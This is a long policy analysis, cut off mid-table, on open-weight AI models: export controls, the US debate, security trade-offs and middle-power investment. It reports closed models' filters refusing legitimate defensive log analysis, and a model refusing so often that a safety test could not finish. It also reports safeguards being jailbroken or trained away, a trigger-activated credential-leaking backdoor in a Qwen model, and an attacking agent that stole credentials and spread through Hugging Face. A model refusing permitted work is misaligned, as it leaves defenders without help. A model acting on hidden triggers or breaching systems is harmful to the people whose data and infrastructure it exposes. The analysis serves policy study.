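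Some evidence counts against the idea that Beijing is stopping the outflow of open weights, including the promise of easier licences for open releases, Xi's speech, and the ministry's statement that companies can still freely export most AI technology. The ministry gives misuse in attacks on critical infrastructure and defence as its reason for the controls. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing isn't stopping the outflow now but is showing that it can.

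Events since then fit Thorbecke's view best. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 4 November, nineteen days after the draft came out, so the temporary rules evidently didn't prevent the release. It doesn't show what the final rules will allow, though, because, as ChinaTalk points out, the exemption for published technology gives developers a reason to rush to release large models before the rules take effect.

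Most national language models are less exposed. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* notes, for example, that Japan's Rakuten AI 3.0 builds on DeepSeek-V3. No DeepSeek model exceeds the limit of 2 trillion parameters, and the smaller Qwen models that most teams adapt are far below it. Under the size test alone, a ministry that fine-tunes a small model would be little affected, while one that wants the strongest open model for coding or cyber defence could lose its supply. The ranking test could also cover a small model if it came into the top ten for use or efficiency.

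### The American debate

The United States can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, but it can make the weights harder to use and later models harder to train. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within about a week, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of covertly distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations were possible. American firms need a licence to supply any organisation on the Entity List. A listing wouldn't affect copies of Kimi that people had already downloaded, but it could leave Moonshot AI with fewer chips and suppliers for its next model. Beijing said it would retaliate against any penalties (Shepard and Eastland, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*).

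Supporters of restrictions think that restrictions would also improve the American supply. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* argues that Chinese models are displacing American open-source developers, and that running them on American hardware doesn't remove all the risks. On this view, shutting out Kimi would make room for American models such as Arcee AI's. That might happen, but the Manhattan Institute thinks American developers lose users because they publish so irregularly, and a ban wouldn't make them publish more often.

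Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes a milder rule requiring any model, American or Chinese, to pass safety tests before being sold in the United States. The rule would formally treat open and closed developers alike, but a closed developer whose model fails can add a filter on its servers, while a developer of open weights may have to retrain the model because users can remove filters.

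In an open letter dated 24 July, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), much of the technology industry objected to restrictions on open models. The signers argue that open weights let organisations choose a model at the right cost for each task, increase competition, and give customers control of their data. They concede that nobody can recall weights after release. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to compute, invest in shared datasets and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation as a common technique and want narrower laws against its unlawful uses.

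Most of the signers would profit from cheap open models, whoever makes them. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell the chips that run them, and Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out machines. Uber, Spotify and DoorDash use AI in their products and would like to pay less for it. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that build on other people's models. Two days earlier, 179 start-ups had told the White House in their own letter that access to foreign open models was a matter of commercial survival, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*. These interests don't make the signers' arguments wrong, since buyers elsewhere gain from the same competition.

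But the letter doesn't commit anyone to publish anything. Google signed it and keeps its strongest models closed. So does OpenAI, which added its name a few days later, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. The signers are defending the freedom to publish, but a government that plans to build on open weights also needs developers to publish new ones every year.

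Anthropic didn't sign. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused it of lobbying to hamper Chinese competitors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He called for tighter chip controls, action against illicit distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. AI Central observes that these proposals match Anthropic's commercial position, because the first two protect its investment in training. Those two would also affect the supply of open weights, since Chinese developers rely on foreign chips and may rely on distillation.

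The Manhattan Institute is unusual in proposing a way to make the American supply dependable. American developers have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, a legal protection that would let them cooperate against security threats and model theft. The institute would grant it only to developers that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests. Each model would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and no threat to its owner's trade secrets. The institute admits that the range of models meeting all three conditions is narrow. Developers could also decline the offer, and would have the most reason to when their models were far ahead.

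### What a cut-off costs

On the day developers stop publishing, people who already have the weights lose nothing. The Hindustan Times compares the developer to the author of a textbook, who has no part in what happens when somebody reads it. The loss comes later, as newer models overtake the old one. A rough estimate adds the time since the cut-off to the lag on the day it happened:

gap ≈ speed × (lag + time since the cut-off)

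This table uses the same speeds and lags that were used earlier for the four scaling trajectories, so only the steady row is based on measurements.

| Trajectory | Gap at the cut-off (points) | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Steady lag | 5 | 20 | 35 |
| Widening lag | 11 | 26 | 41 |
| Acceleration | 10 | 40 | 70 |

In a slowdown, users with two-year-old weights would be about as far behind as users of the newest open models were in 2026, when Epoch AI measured a gap of 8 points. Few of those with old weights would need to hurry. With a steady lag, the gap would reach 20 points after one year, more than the distance between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In an acceleration, it would reach 40 points after one year. If the speed then doubled again, the gap would be 100 points after two years instead of 70.

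Part of each gap would have existed even if developers had kept publishing, because open models trail closed ones. In the steady case, the cut-off itself accounts for 15 points of the gap per year. It accounts for less when the lag is widening, because open models would have improved more slowly anyway. If the lag grew from four months to nine during the year after the cut-off, open models would have gained only about 9 points that year.

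If new open weights stop being released, it doesn't matter for threshold uses until the threshold rises, as long as users can still find machines and software to run the old model. Competitive uses, especially cyber defence, start to suffer within the first month.

The formula is too pessimistic because it assumes that the old weights never improve. Jin and colleagues used standard tests of reasoning and knowledge to compare official releases with versions that other people had fine-tuned. In every size class, the best of these versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals. The advantage shrank as models got bigger, so fine-tuning would help a hospital with a 12-billion-parameter model more than a cloud company that hosts Kimi. A well-funded group could also continue the later stages of training on the old base model, as Z.ai did to make GLM-5.3. That takes chips and skilled staff, and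 nobody knows how many times it can be repeated before the base model becomes the limit.

A partial cut-off would do much less harm. If Chinese developers stopped publishing while others continued, users would have to fall back on American models. At release, Amazon's Ergo was 111 days further behind the best closed models than Kimi K3.1 Pro was, so the switch would add about that much to the lag. The added lag would mean a loss of about 1 point in a slowdown, 5 points at the present speed and 9 in an acceleration. This assumes that Amazon and others would keep publishing without Chinese competition, though they might have less reason to.

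The cost in money is harder to estimate. By Nagle and Yue's figures for 2025, training one leading model as a replacement would have cost a country about as much as the highest estimate of what all users of open models together would have lost in a year through higher prices. The loss would be larger today because people use open models far more. The calculation also leaves out benefits other than lower prices, such as keeping data on site or being safe from a foreign government's order.

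An organisation can partly protect itself at almost no cost by keeping a copy of the best model available before the rules change. The files of Kimi K3 fit on a single 2-terabyte drive, and the Chinese draft exempts weights that are already public. The organisation would still need servers to run the model. A stored copy is a good reserve if AI progress slows, but if progress accelerates, the owner would have perhaps a few months to arrange something better.

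## Security costs and benefits of released weights

No developer or government can take back a downloaded copy of a model's weights. This protects users from losing access, but it also lets criminals keep their copies, which is the main security objection to publishing the weights of very capable models.

### What changes when weights are public

Once a model's weights are released, its developer can't respond to misuse by closing accounts, tightening filters or withdrawing the model, and an improved version reaches only the users who choose to install it. AISI calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

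The developer also can't see what people do with a released model. Anthropic screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons, but nobody screens requests to a downloaded model (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarizing an MIT Technology Review article). The developer therefore lacks the information it needs to judge whether publishing the model did any harm.

Users can also train the safeguards away while leaving most of the model's abilities intact. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count thousands of altered versions on Hugging Face in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. Özcan and colleagues wrote in an earlier report that users can weaken safeguards by accident while fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose.

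Some models are released with few safeguards. The non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 hacking and biology tasks with dangerous uses, and it refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In Anthropic's tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison. Its own filters have failed too, as Amazon's researchers showed with Fable 5, but Anthropic could repair Fable 5 for every user at once.

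Users of open models face another risk, because anybody can alter weights and republish them. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that ProjectDiscovery researchers hid a backdoor in a small Qwen model, which made it leak a project's credentials when a particular trigger appeared. The article also cites guidance from Microsoft and Nvidia, who advise users to check a file's cryptographic signature before testing the model's behavior. A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since its developer signed it, but doesn't rule out a backdoor that the developer added before signing.

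### The marginal effect of a release

The marginal effect of a release is what it adds to what people could already do with closed services and older open models. OpenAI assessed its open-weight model gpt-oss this way in 2025. It trained a copy for malicious tasks, concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones, and published it. Özcan and colleagues object that each release raises the baseline for the next, so ten releases can each pass the test even if nobody would have approved their combined effect in a single release.

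Defenders also gain from a release. Volunteers who maintain free software, and countries that are not on Washington's list of approved partners, can use a published model without asking permission. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that attackers ignore guardrails anyway and that open models are the fastest way to give defenders equal tools (Forlini 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Researchers can also study the model directly. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation says that people can fix flaws once they can see them, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. That argument comes from open-source software and applies only partly to models, because nobody can read a trillion weights the way a programmer reads code.

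If one developer withholds a model, another may publish an equivalent. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a June 2026 warning from the Five Eyes cyber agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as a sign that they no longer expect to keep strong hacking tools from malicious users. If so, withholding one model deprives defenders of some benefit and achieves little. But every developer can use this argument to justify a release, and if they all do, they cause the spread that each said was inevitable.

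Even if attackers would get a capability anyway, they usually get it later. AISI puts the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, and defenders can use that time. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 appeared. The number of discoveries overstates the protection, because a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix.

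### A model of who withholding delays

Withholding a model helps only if it delays attackers more than it hurts defenders. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns this into a mathematical model. A laboratory has a model that is useful for both attack and defence, and a planner acting for society chooses among four policies:

- controlled access through a hosted service
- early access for selected defenders, followed by public release
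- open weights with default safeguards
- open weights with almost no safeguards

The choice to release weights affects three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a hosted model or find a foreign equivalent. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are spread across many organisations, often with little money.

| Variable | Meaning | Baseline value |
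|---|---|---|
| λS | Rate at which sophisticated adversaries find a substitute | 0.95 a year (1.05 years on average) |
| λD | Rate at which defenders find a substitute | 0.70 a year (1.43 years on average) |
| q | Usefulness of the model | 1.10 for adversaries, 0.95 for defenders |
| n | Defensive reach, or how widely defenders take part | 0.18 under control, 1.00 with open weights |
| b | Access benefit per year, such as privacy, competition and local control | 0.08 under control, 0.34 with safeguarded open weights |
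| m | Opportunistic misuse per year | 0.02 under control, 0.24 with safeguards, 0.62 without |
| I | One-off cost of a release that nobody can recall | 0.38 with safeguards, 0.52 without |
| ρ | Discount rate, which makes later effects count for less | 0.35 a year |

Welfare is the discounted sum of each year's access benefits minus that year's harm, less the one-off cost. Harm rises when adversaries have the model and falls when defenders have it, and greater defensive reach reduces it further.

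The capability that a release adds for a group after t years is

added capability = q × e^(−λt)

where e^(−λt) is the probability that the group would still have no substitute. At the baseline rates, 39 per cent of sophisticated adversaries and 50 per cent of defenders would still lack one after a year. After adjusting for usefulness, the release adds 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders, so defenders gain slightly more. The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster. With λS at 0.2, λD at 1.5 and equal usefulness, the release adds 0.82 for adversaries and only 0.22 for defenders. Opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes, so they gain nearly the full capability in either case.

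In a simplified version, where harm rises in proportion to capability, controlled access is better than open release as long as adversaries find substitutes more slowly than a threshold rate:

λ* = ρ × θ ÷ (1 − θ)

Here θ compares the net loss a release would cause if sophisticated adversaries could never find a substitute with the total harm those adversaries would do with the model. The net loss includes everyone else's gains and losses. The table uses the baseline discount rate and illustrative values of θ.

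| θ | Withholding is better if adversaries need, on average, more than |
|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 8.6 years |
| 50 per cent | 2.9 years |
| 75 per cent | 11 months |
| 90 per cent | 4 months |

If adversaries need about a year, as in the baseline, withholding is better only when θ is above 73 per cent. Withholding is always better if opportunistic misuse or the one-off cost is so large that θ exceeds 100 per cent, and release is always better if θ is below zero.

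Early access for defenders works only if they finish deploying protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. In the baseline, defenders need just under five months on average to deploy, and a one-year early-access window succeeds 70 per cent of the time. A five-month window, roughly the time between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, succeeds 55 per cent of the time. If defenders need two years and adversaries three months, a one-year window succeeds only 11 per cent of the time, and a longer one hardly helps.

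In the full model, early access for defenders ranks narrowly ahead of safeguarded open weights at the baseline, followed by controlled access and then unrestricted weights. Commey also tested 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Safeguarded open weights were best in 44 per cent of them, early access in 31 per cent, controlled access in 18 per cent and unrestricted weights in 7 per cent. These figures are not probabilities, and they change with the ranges chosen for the inputs. Controlled access was best in 32 per cent of cases with wider ranges and 8 per cent with narrower ones.

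Commey says that all of the baseline values are illustrative, because nobody has measured how quickly adversaries or defenders find substitutes. Commey's model also assumes that the two groups search independently. In practice, the most likely substitute for a closed model is another developer's open one, which reaches both groups on the same day, so the outcome depends on who can use it first. That release would also reach opportunistic attackers. Commey's model assumes that controlled access can keep them out indefinitely, so it is too favourable to control when rivals are about to publish.

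Other assumptions favour release. Commey's baseline assumes defenders can use open weights immediately, but Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, far more than a small hospital has. When Commey added delays, immediate release with safeguards did better than giving defenders early access only if defenders put the AI model to use sooner than sophisticated adversaries did. Commey's model also treats a substitute AI model as either adequate or useless, though an older one may be good enough for some attacks but not others.

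### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, an attacking agent broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. It left a log of more than 17,000 events, and the security team wanted AI agents to analyze all of it. This meant submitting real attack commands to the models, and the closed services' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker.

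*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the blocked models as Claude Opus and Fable, though Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) doesn't name them. Using GLM-5.2 on its own machines, the Hugging Face team did in hours what would usually take days.

The case is good evidence that filters can stop legitimate defensive work when time is short. It also suggests that this kind of work doesn't need the best model, since GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models at hacking. But nobody has compared open and closed models on the same log, or counted how often filters block other defenders. Hugging Face also had chips and engineers available, which many victims of an attack would lack.

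Other remedies might also have worked. Commey suggests that providers could offer identified investigators an emergency mode, or that an organisation could keep a tested model on its own servers without anyone publishing the weights. The case also provides little evidence about how attackers use open models, because the intruder was running on OpenAI's internal models with reduced safeguards.

David Sacks concluded from the case that American developers shouldn't limit their models on tasks that Chinese models perform without refusing. Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, writing that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising defenders to have a tested model ready on their own machines before an attack. GLM-5.2 was already public, so the case is better evidence for keeping such models available than for publishing much stronger ones.

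### How the balance shifts as models improve

In Anthropic's tests of whether a model can take full control of a vulnerable program, GLM-5.2 never succeeded, while GLM-5.3, its successor two months later, did so in 4 per cent of 100 tasks. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*).

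Z.ai wanted a better coding agent that was also good at finding software flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's score for exploiting flaws also more than doubled in Z.ai's own tests, from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent, which Z.ai had not intended. A developer can therefore reach a dangerous level of capability without aiming for it, and will find out only by testing before release.

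The same article suggested that the alarm might be exaggerated, because in July Kimi K3 had not managed the most serious kind of attack on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. Anthropic's later results for GLM-5.3 weaken that argument, but they don't show that the model can attack well-defended networks. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Help Net Security).

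The harmless release of one version is not evidence that the next is safe. A developer can publish a withheld model later but can't withdraw a published one, which is a reason to wait when the evidence is unclear. However, defenders go without the model while the developer waits.

The security effects of releasing weights depend on how fast the frontier advances and how closely open models follow it. If progress slows, each release adds little to what is already public, and governments have time to see how people use it. If open models fall further behind closed ones, they are less useful to buyers but also less of a security concern, because defenders with access to closed models have a larger lead. Open models would be most useful if the frontier accelerated and they stayed close behind, but a single new version could then pass several dangerous capability levels at once.

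Governments would have the strongest reason to restrict open models once those models become very powerful, and both Washington and Beijing have shown that they react to capability. The American order of June 2026 covered two of the most capable closed models, and China's draft export rules target models in the global top ten. A government that plans on free access to very powerful open models is therefore betting that other governments will not restrict them.

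### Tiered release and its opponents

Özcan and colleagues propose replacing the choice between open and closed models with tiers. A developer would have to show that a model is safe to release, and more capable models would have to meet stricter conditions. In the highest tier, only verified users with approved purposes might get the weights. They also propose stronger protections outside AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, and research on safeguards that are harder to remove.

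Some developers already release models in stages. Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 and planned about two weeks of checks before publishing the weights. But this was voluntary, and no common standard exists. Özcan and colleagues point out that, with hardly any testing, one company can publish a model that another considers too dangerous. Also, if weights restricted to verified users leak even once, they become public.

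Commey would tie any delay to results, such as tested repairs and the number of systems protected, rather than to a fixed number of months. Before claiming that withholding gains time, a developer would also have to list who it delays and what they could use instead. This would make it harder to present a commercial decision as a security measure.

Sacks, who opposes limits on open weights, accuses the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater danger at present is a government that favours one kind of model, harming innovation and liberty. It accepts that cybersecurity and the use of Chinese models in some infrastructure deserve discussion, but opposes rules aimed at openness itself.

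The suspicion about motives has some basis, since a closed developer earns more from restricted access whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. But companies that publish weights also gain users and influence, while misuse harms other people. Cato's objection is weaker against tiers based on a model's capabilities.

Enforcing a tiered system is the harder problem. If only American developers followed it, attackers could download a Chinese model of similar strength a few months later. If China and the United States both enforced one, it could delay dangerous models almost everywhere, but it would also delay them for the small countries and security teams that have no access to the best closed models. Such a system would need to give those defenders early access.

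## Does investing in openness pay in every scaling trajectory?

Governments have to choose between chips, models and tools before they know how fast the best models will improve or who will be allowed to use them. The Tony Blair Institute argues that they can safely invest in openness without knowing. Its paper of February 2026 makes the case in three steps:

1. On any trajectory, the adoption of AI depends to some degree on efficiency, interoperability and adaptability.
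2. Openness promotes all three.
3. Openness is therefore, like compute, a sound investment on every plausible trajectory.

Besides open weights, the Institute's idea of openness includes free software, public datasets, common standards and shared tests. It wants governments to fund these and to favour open standards when they buy. A month later, in *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026), the Institute called open source "a safe bet" and said it would remain critical even if closed models far surpassed open ones.

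### What adoption depends on

The Institute's example of efficiency is a scientist organising a huge set of astronomical data. She needs a small model trained on that data, and a superintelligent system that costs hundreds of thousands of pounds to run would be a waste. Its example of adaptability is medical diagnosis, where doctors need tools built for the job. Interoperability should matter more as companies link several AI agents and want to replace one without rebuilding the rest.

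People who study quite different users agree with much of this. The British defence think tank RUSI, in *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, thinks a model close to the best is enough for the overwhelming majority of uses, though it accepts that some military uses may need a model that is milliseconds faster than the enemy's. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, describes African developers' choice of model as a practical matter of affordability, access and agency.

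The phrase "to some degree" weakens the claim, which would still be true if efficiency decided only 1 per cent of adoption, and would then be of little use to a finance ministry. In a slowdown, when all the leading models are about equally good, price and fit would decide most purchases. In an acceleration, a company whose competitor has a much stronger model will mainly want that model. Stronger models could also make adaptability and interoperability less scarce, because a ministry gains less from having connectors that are easy to replace if a model can rewrite them all in an afternoon.

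The Institute's own case study attributes much of the success of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to the tools, tests and interfaces around the model, and concludes that value increasingly lies in those layers. That may be right, but Anthropic built the layers itself around a closed model, and it keeps the revenue. The example supports investing in these layers, but it doesn't show that any of them have to be open.

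### Whether openness provides it

The evidence is stronger for some benefits than for others. Open models are much cheaper per token, but the saving shrinks when they need more attempts or run on machines that are often idle. They are clearly easier to adapt. Interoperability comes mostly from shared interfaces, and the Institute's main example is the Model Context Protocol, which was published by a developer of closed models. So the claim that openness promotes all three benefits is strongest for standards and software, and weaker for weights.

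The Institute concedes much of this in its procurement advice. Some government work may need cutting-edge capability that open models lack. For some general purposes an off-the-shelf product will cost less, and some departments lack the staff to test, adapt and maintain a model. The Institute also says that quotas for open-source purchases tend not to work, and it recommends deciding case by case. This advice is consistent with its conclusion, since a country can benefit from an open ecosystem while some of its ministries buy closed services. But it means that the benefits have to be shown for each use.

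Openness can also limit the buyer's freedom. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) warns that dominant firms can use open releases to entrench their position while profiting from others' contributions. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports more than 200,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen and predicts that whichever country supplies such building blocks will have lasting influence over standards. A shared standard that any company can implement limits this danger better than a popular family of weights does.

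All of these benefits also depend on someone continuing to publish open models. The Institute considers a future in which open models fall further behind, which is different from one in which developers stop releasing the best new weights. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht warns middle powers against assuming that they will find the AI they need somewhere. Software, datasets and tests are less exposed to this risk because their users can maintain them without the original developer.

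### From a benefit to a good investment

Even if both premises are true, the investment may not be sound, because a benefit can exist on every trajectory and be smaller than its cost on some of them. For example, a hypothetical programme might cost €50 million a year and bring benefits of €200 million in a slowdown, €120 million with a steady lag, €40 million with a widening lag and €10 million in an acceleration. It would lose money on the last two trajectories. Even where it made a profit, the same €50 million might have earned more elsewhere.

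The Institute estimates that a typical economy would lose 2.2 per cent of GDP in the long run if contributions to open-source software stopped everywhere. It values such software at about £46.5 billion to British business in 2020, three times what the aerospace industry contributes in an average year. These figures measure the value of all open-source software together, but a planner needs to know what another £50 million would add. That could be a great deal for a neglected security library or almost nothing for one more chatbot. The figures also describe software that programmers have used for decades, and they may not apply to model weights that go out of date within months.

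Investing in openness also has a free-rider problem. A country that spends nothing on Linux can still use it, so much of what one government pays for will benefit the others. This weakens the claim in the Tony Blair Institute's *Open-source AI critical for middle powers' global standing* (2026) that countries failing to support a domestic open ecosystem will be at a significant disadvantage. But neglecting shared software can hurt everyone. In 2021 a flaw in Log4j, a small free logging program, put governments, banks and infrastructure at risk worldwide. The main benefit a country keeps for itself is the skill of the people it pays, and that is the Institute's best reason for doing the work at home.

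How large a benefit has to be also depends on the state of the treasury. *Sovereign AI* (2025) treats the decision as a planner's problem with two weights: α, the value placed on national control, and μ, the cost to the economy of raising public money. Spending has to clear a bar of

μ ÷ α

which is low in the Gulf states, where money is plentiful and governments care a lot about control. The United Arab Emirates has paid for Arabic and open models on that basis. A heavily indebted European country with the same technology would face a higher bar, and the same programme could be sensible in Abu Dhabi and wasteful in Rome. The calculation also counts data and compute as complements.

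The Institute's comparison with compute is less reassuring than it seems. Chips are a good purchase when they are ready during a shortage, have users waiting and remain free of foreign restrictions. Whether openness is a good investment also depends on conditions, though different ones.

### Best everywhere or acceptable everywhere

If an investment were best on every trajectory, a planner could choose it without consulting the forecasts. An investment that is only acceptable on every trajectory never falls far short of the best alternative, but something else may beat it each time. The Institute's phrase "durable strategic choice" implies only that openness is acceptable on every trajectory. In the same paper, the Institute also advises leaders to secure access to frontier AI, which would be odd advice if openness were always best.

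Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, doubt that any one strategy is best in every scenario. They distinguish four worlds, each with its own best strategy, by the speed of frontier progress and the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or other cheap alternatives. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large, so the United States has both the means and the motive to restrict access. A country's best protection may then be an indispensable place in the AI supply chain, or some other tie that makes Washington reluctant to cut it off.

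They propose this kind of leverage as an investment that holds up in almost every scaling trajectory, and they think it is worth most in the ones that are most dangerous for middle powers. Openness, by contrast, is worth most when progress is slow or open models are close behind, which is when a middle power has least to fear. But few countries have anything like the Dutch monopoly on the most advanced chip-making machines, whereas any country can hire people to maintain software.

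Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, attacks the leverage strategy itself. She thinks tying European industry to American laboratories would lead to further capture, and she ridicules forecasts that Europe will be finished in five years without frontier models. Her objection is strongest against deals in which Europe offers cheap energy and tax breaks for American data centres, because a country that has given these has little left to withhold, whereas a supplier of scarce machines is in a stronger position.

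### A worked example with invented scores

The invented scores below illustrate the difference between the best choice and an acceptable one. They rate, from 0 to 10, what the same sum of money would achieve for a middle power on each trajectory. The figure in brackets is regret, the shortfall from the best choice on that trajectory. If adaptation scores highest at 8 and compute scores 4, buying compute has a regret of 4.

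| Investment | Slowdown | Steady lag | Widening lag | Acceleration | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 5 (3) | 2 (5) | 1 (6) | 0 (8) | 8 |
| Adapting open models | 8 (0) | 7 (0) | 3 (4) | 2 (6) | 6 |
| Shared tools and data | 7 (1) | 7 (0) | 5 (2) | 3 (5) | 5 |
| Compute | 4 (4) | 6 (1) | 7 (0) | 8 (0) | 4 |

The scores are loosely based on the evidence. An adapted model stays ahead for years in a slowdown but is overtaken almost immediately in an acceleration. Tools and data outlast any single model, but they lose value if users move to closed services or if stronger models can write the tools themselves. Compute scores lowest in a slowdown, when a chip shortage is most likely to ease, and highest in an acceleration, when demand for chips is strongest.

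No investment is best in every column, so a planner can't avoid relying on forecasts by picking one that always does best. One cautious rule, minimax regret, is to choose the investment whose largest regret is smallest. Here it selects compute, whose largest regret is 4. The rule does not select openness, although adaptation and tools are both at least as good as compute if the present steady lag continues.

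Splitting the money between tools and compute lowers the largest regret from 4 to 2.5. Assuming that half the money achieves half the result, an even split scores 5.5, 6.5, 6 and 5.5, with regrets of 2.5, 0.5, 1 and 2.5. Tools help in the slowdown and compute helps in the acceleration. Spending two-fifths on adaptation and three-fifths on compute would lower the largest regret to 2.4, but the scores are invented, so that difference is meaningless. In practice, a mixture might do better than either figure because chips and tools are more useful together, or worse because half a data centre is hard to build.

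**When the best models are withheld.** Compute's score of 8 in an acceleration assumes that owning chips gets a country the use of the best models, for instance because developers run them there in exchange for capacity. If Washington keeps those models at home, the chips can run only open models that trail far behind. Suppose compute then scores 2 instead of 8:

| Investment | Largest regret if compute scores 8 | Largest regret if compute scores 2 |
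|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 8 | 6 |
| Adapting open models | 6 | 4 |
| Shared tools and data | 5 | 2 |
| Compute | 4 | 4 |
| Half tools, half compute | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Shared tools and data alone now do best of the options in the table, with 2. Their scores haven't changed, but the rival option is weaker. The change also shows how much of the case for public compute depends on other governments' decisions. A score of 2 may be harsh, because a country shut out of the best models might still earn money by renting out its chips at a high price, even if its cyber defenders went without those models.

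A planner has to decide before knowing which of these accelerations will come. If they are treated as two separate trajectories, the largest regret for tools alone is again 5, while the even split's stays at 2.5. On these scores, the split is the safer choice for a government that can't predict American policy.

Minimax regret ignores probabilities, so an unlikely trajectory counts as much as a likely one. A planner willing to estimate the probabilities can use them to compute a weighted average of the scores instead. If the slowdown, the steady lag and the widening lag are equally likely, compute has a higher average than tools once the chance of an acceleration exceeds about 12 per cent. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the US government would withhold the best models in an acceleration, that threshold rises to 25 per cent. Many forecasters fall on each side of both thresholds, so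 people who agree on every score in the table could still disagree about which to fund.

The table leaves out some ambitious options. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht suggests that sceptics like himself have dismissed sovereign frontier models too readily. He says middle powers' capital markets are too shallow to fund one, so governments would have to pay for it together. He expects some readers to take the plan seriously and others to conclude from its demands that it can't work. If the best models were withheld, a successful coalition might have the highest score, so the 0 for training from scratch applies to a country acting alone.

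Chatham House, by contrast, considers full alignment with the United States or China the most coherent way for many middle powers to secure AI, because the country commits to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. Alignment avoids the expense of hedging but leaves the country dependent on the superpower keeping its guarantee. The events of June 2026 would have worried a country in that position. Winter-Levy and colleagues recount that Washington ordered the cut-off less than two weeks after Anthropic had announced that governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries would get access to Mythos.

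### What should move the money

The first split matters less if the government adjusts it as evidence arrives. The thresholds below are rules of thumb based on the speeds and lags used for the four trajectories. A planner should set them in advance to make them harder to dismiss later.

| Observation | What it suggests | Where extra money should go |
|---|---|---|
| The best models gain fewer than 7 points a year on Epoch AI's index, half the present rate | Slowdown | Adaptation and tools, away from chips |
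| Two strong open releases in a row trail by nine months or more | Widening lag | Compute and contracts for closed models |
| The best models gain 30 points a year or more | Acceleration | Compute, while foreign buyers can still use the best models |
| Foreigners wait longer for a closed model than open developers take to match it | Withheld models | Tools, data and security work on open models |
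| Beijing refuses or delays licences for large open releases | Shrinking supply | Stored copies, data, and joint training with allies |
| Public machines stand idle for months | Too much compute | Engineers and services |
| Researchers and ministries queue for machines | Too little compute | Chips, in stages |

The choice of test can decide which scaling trajectory a planner thinks she is on. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes an earlier comparison by the same researchers between frontier models, whose training budgets grow exponentially, and "meek" models, whose training budgets stay constant. Better chips and methods help both groups. On common measures, including benchmarks whose scores level off near a maximum, the meek models catch up in the long run.

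This result depends on the ceiling. Suppose that better chips and methods triple everyone's effective compute each year, and that the frontier developer also triples its spending. Its effective compute then grows ninefold a year. Suppose further that every tenfold increase in effective compute halves a model's errors on a test and doubles the length of task it can complete. Starting from 40 per cent errors and one-hour tasks, the two developers' models would develop like this:

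| Year | Errors, constant spending | Errors, rising spending | Task length, constant spending | Task length, rising spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
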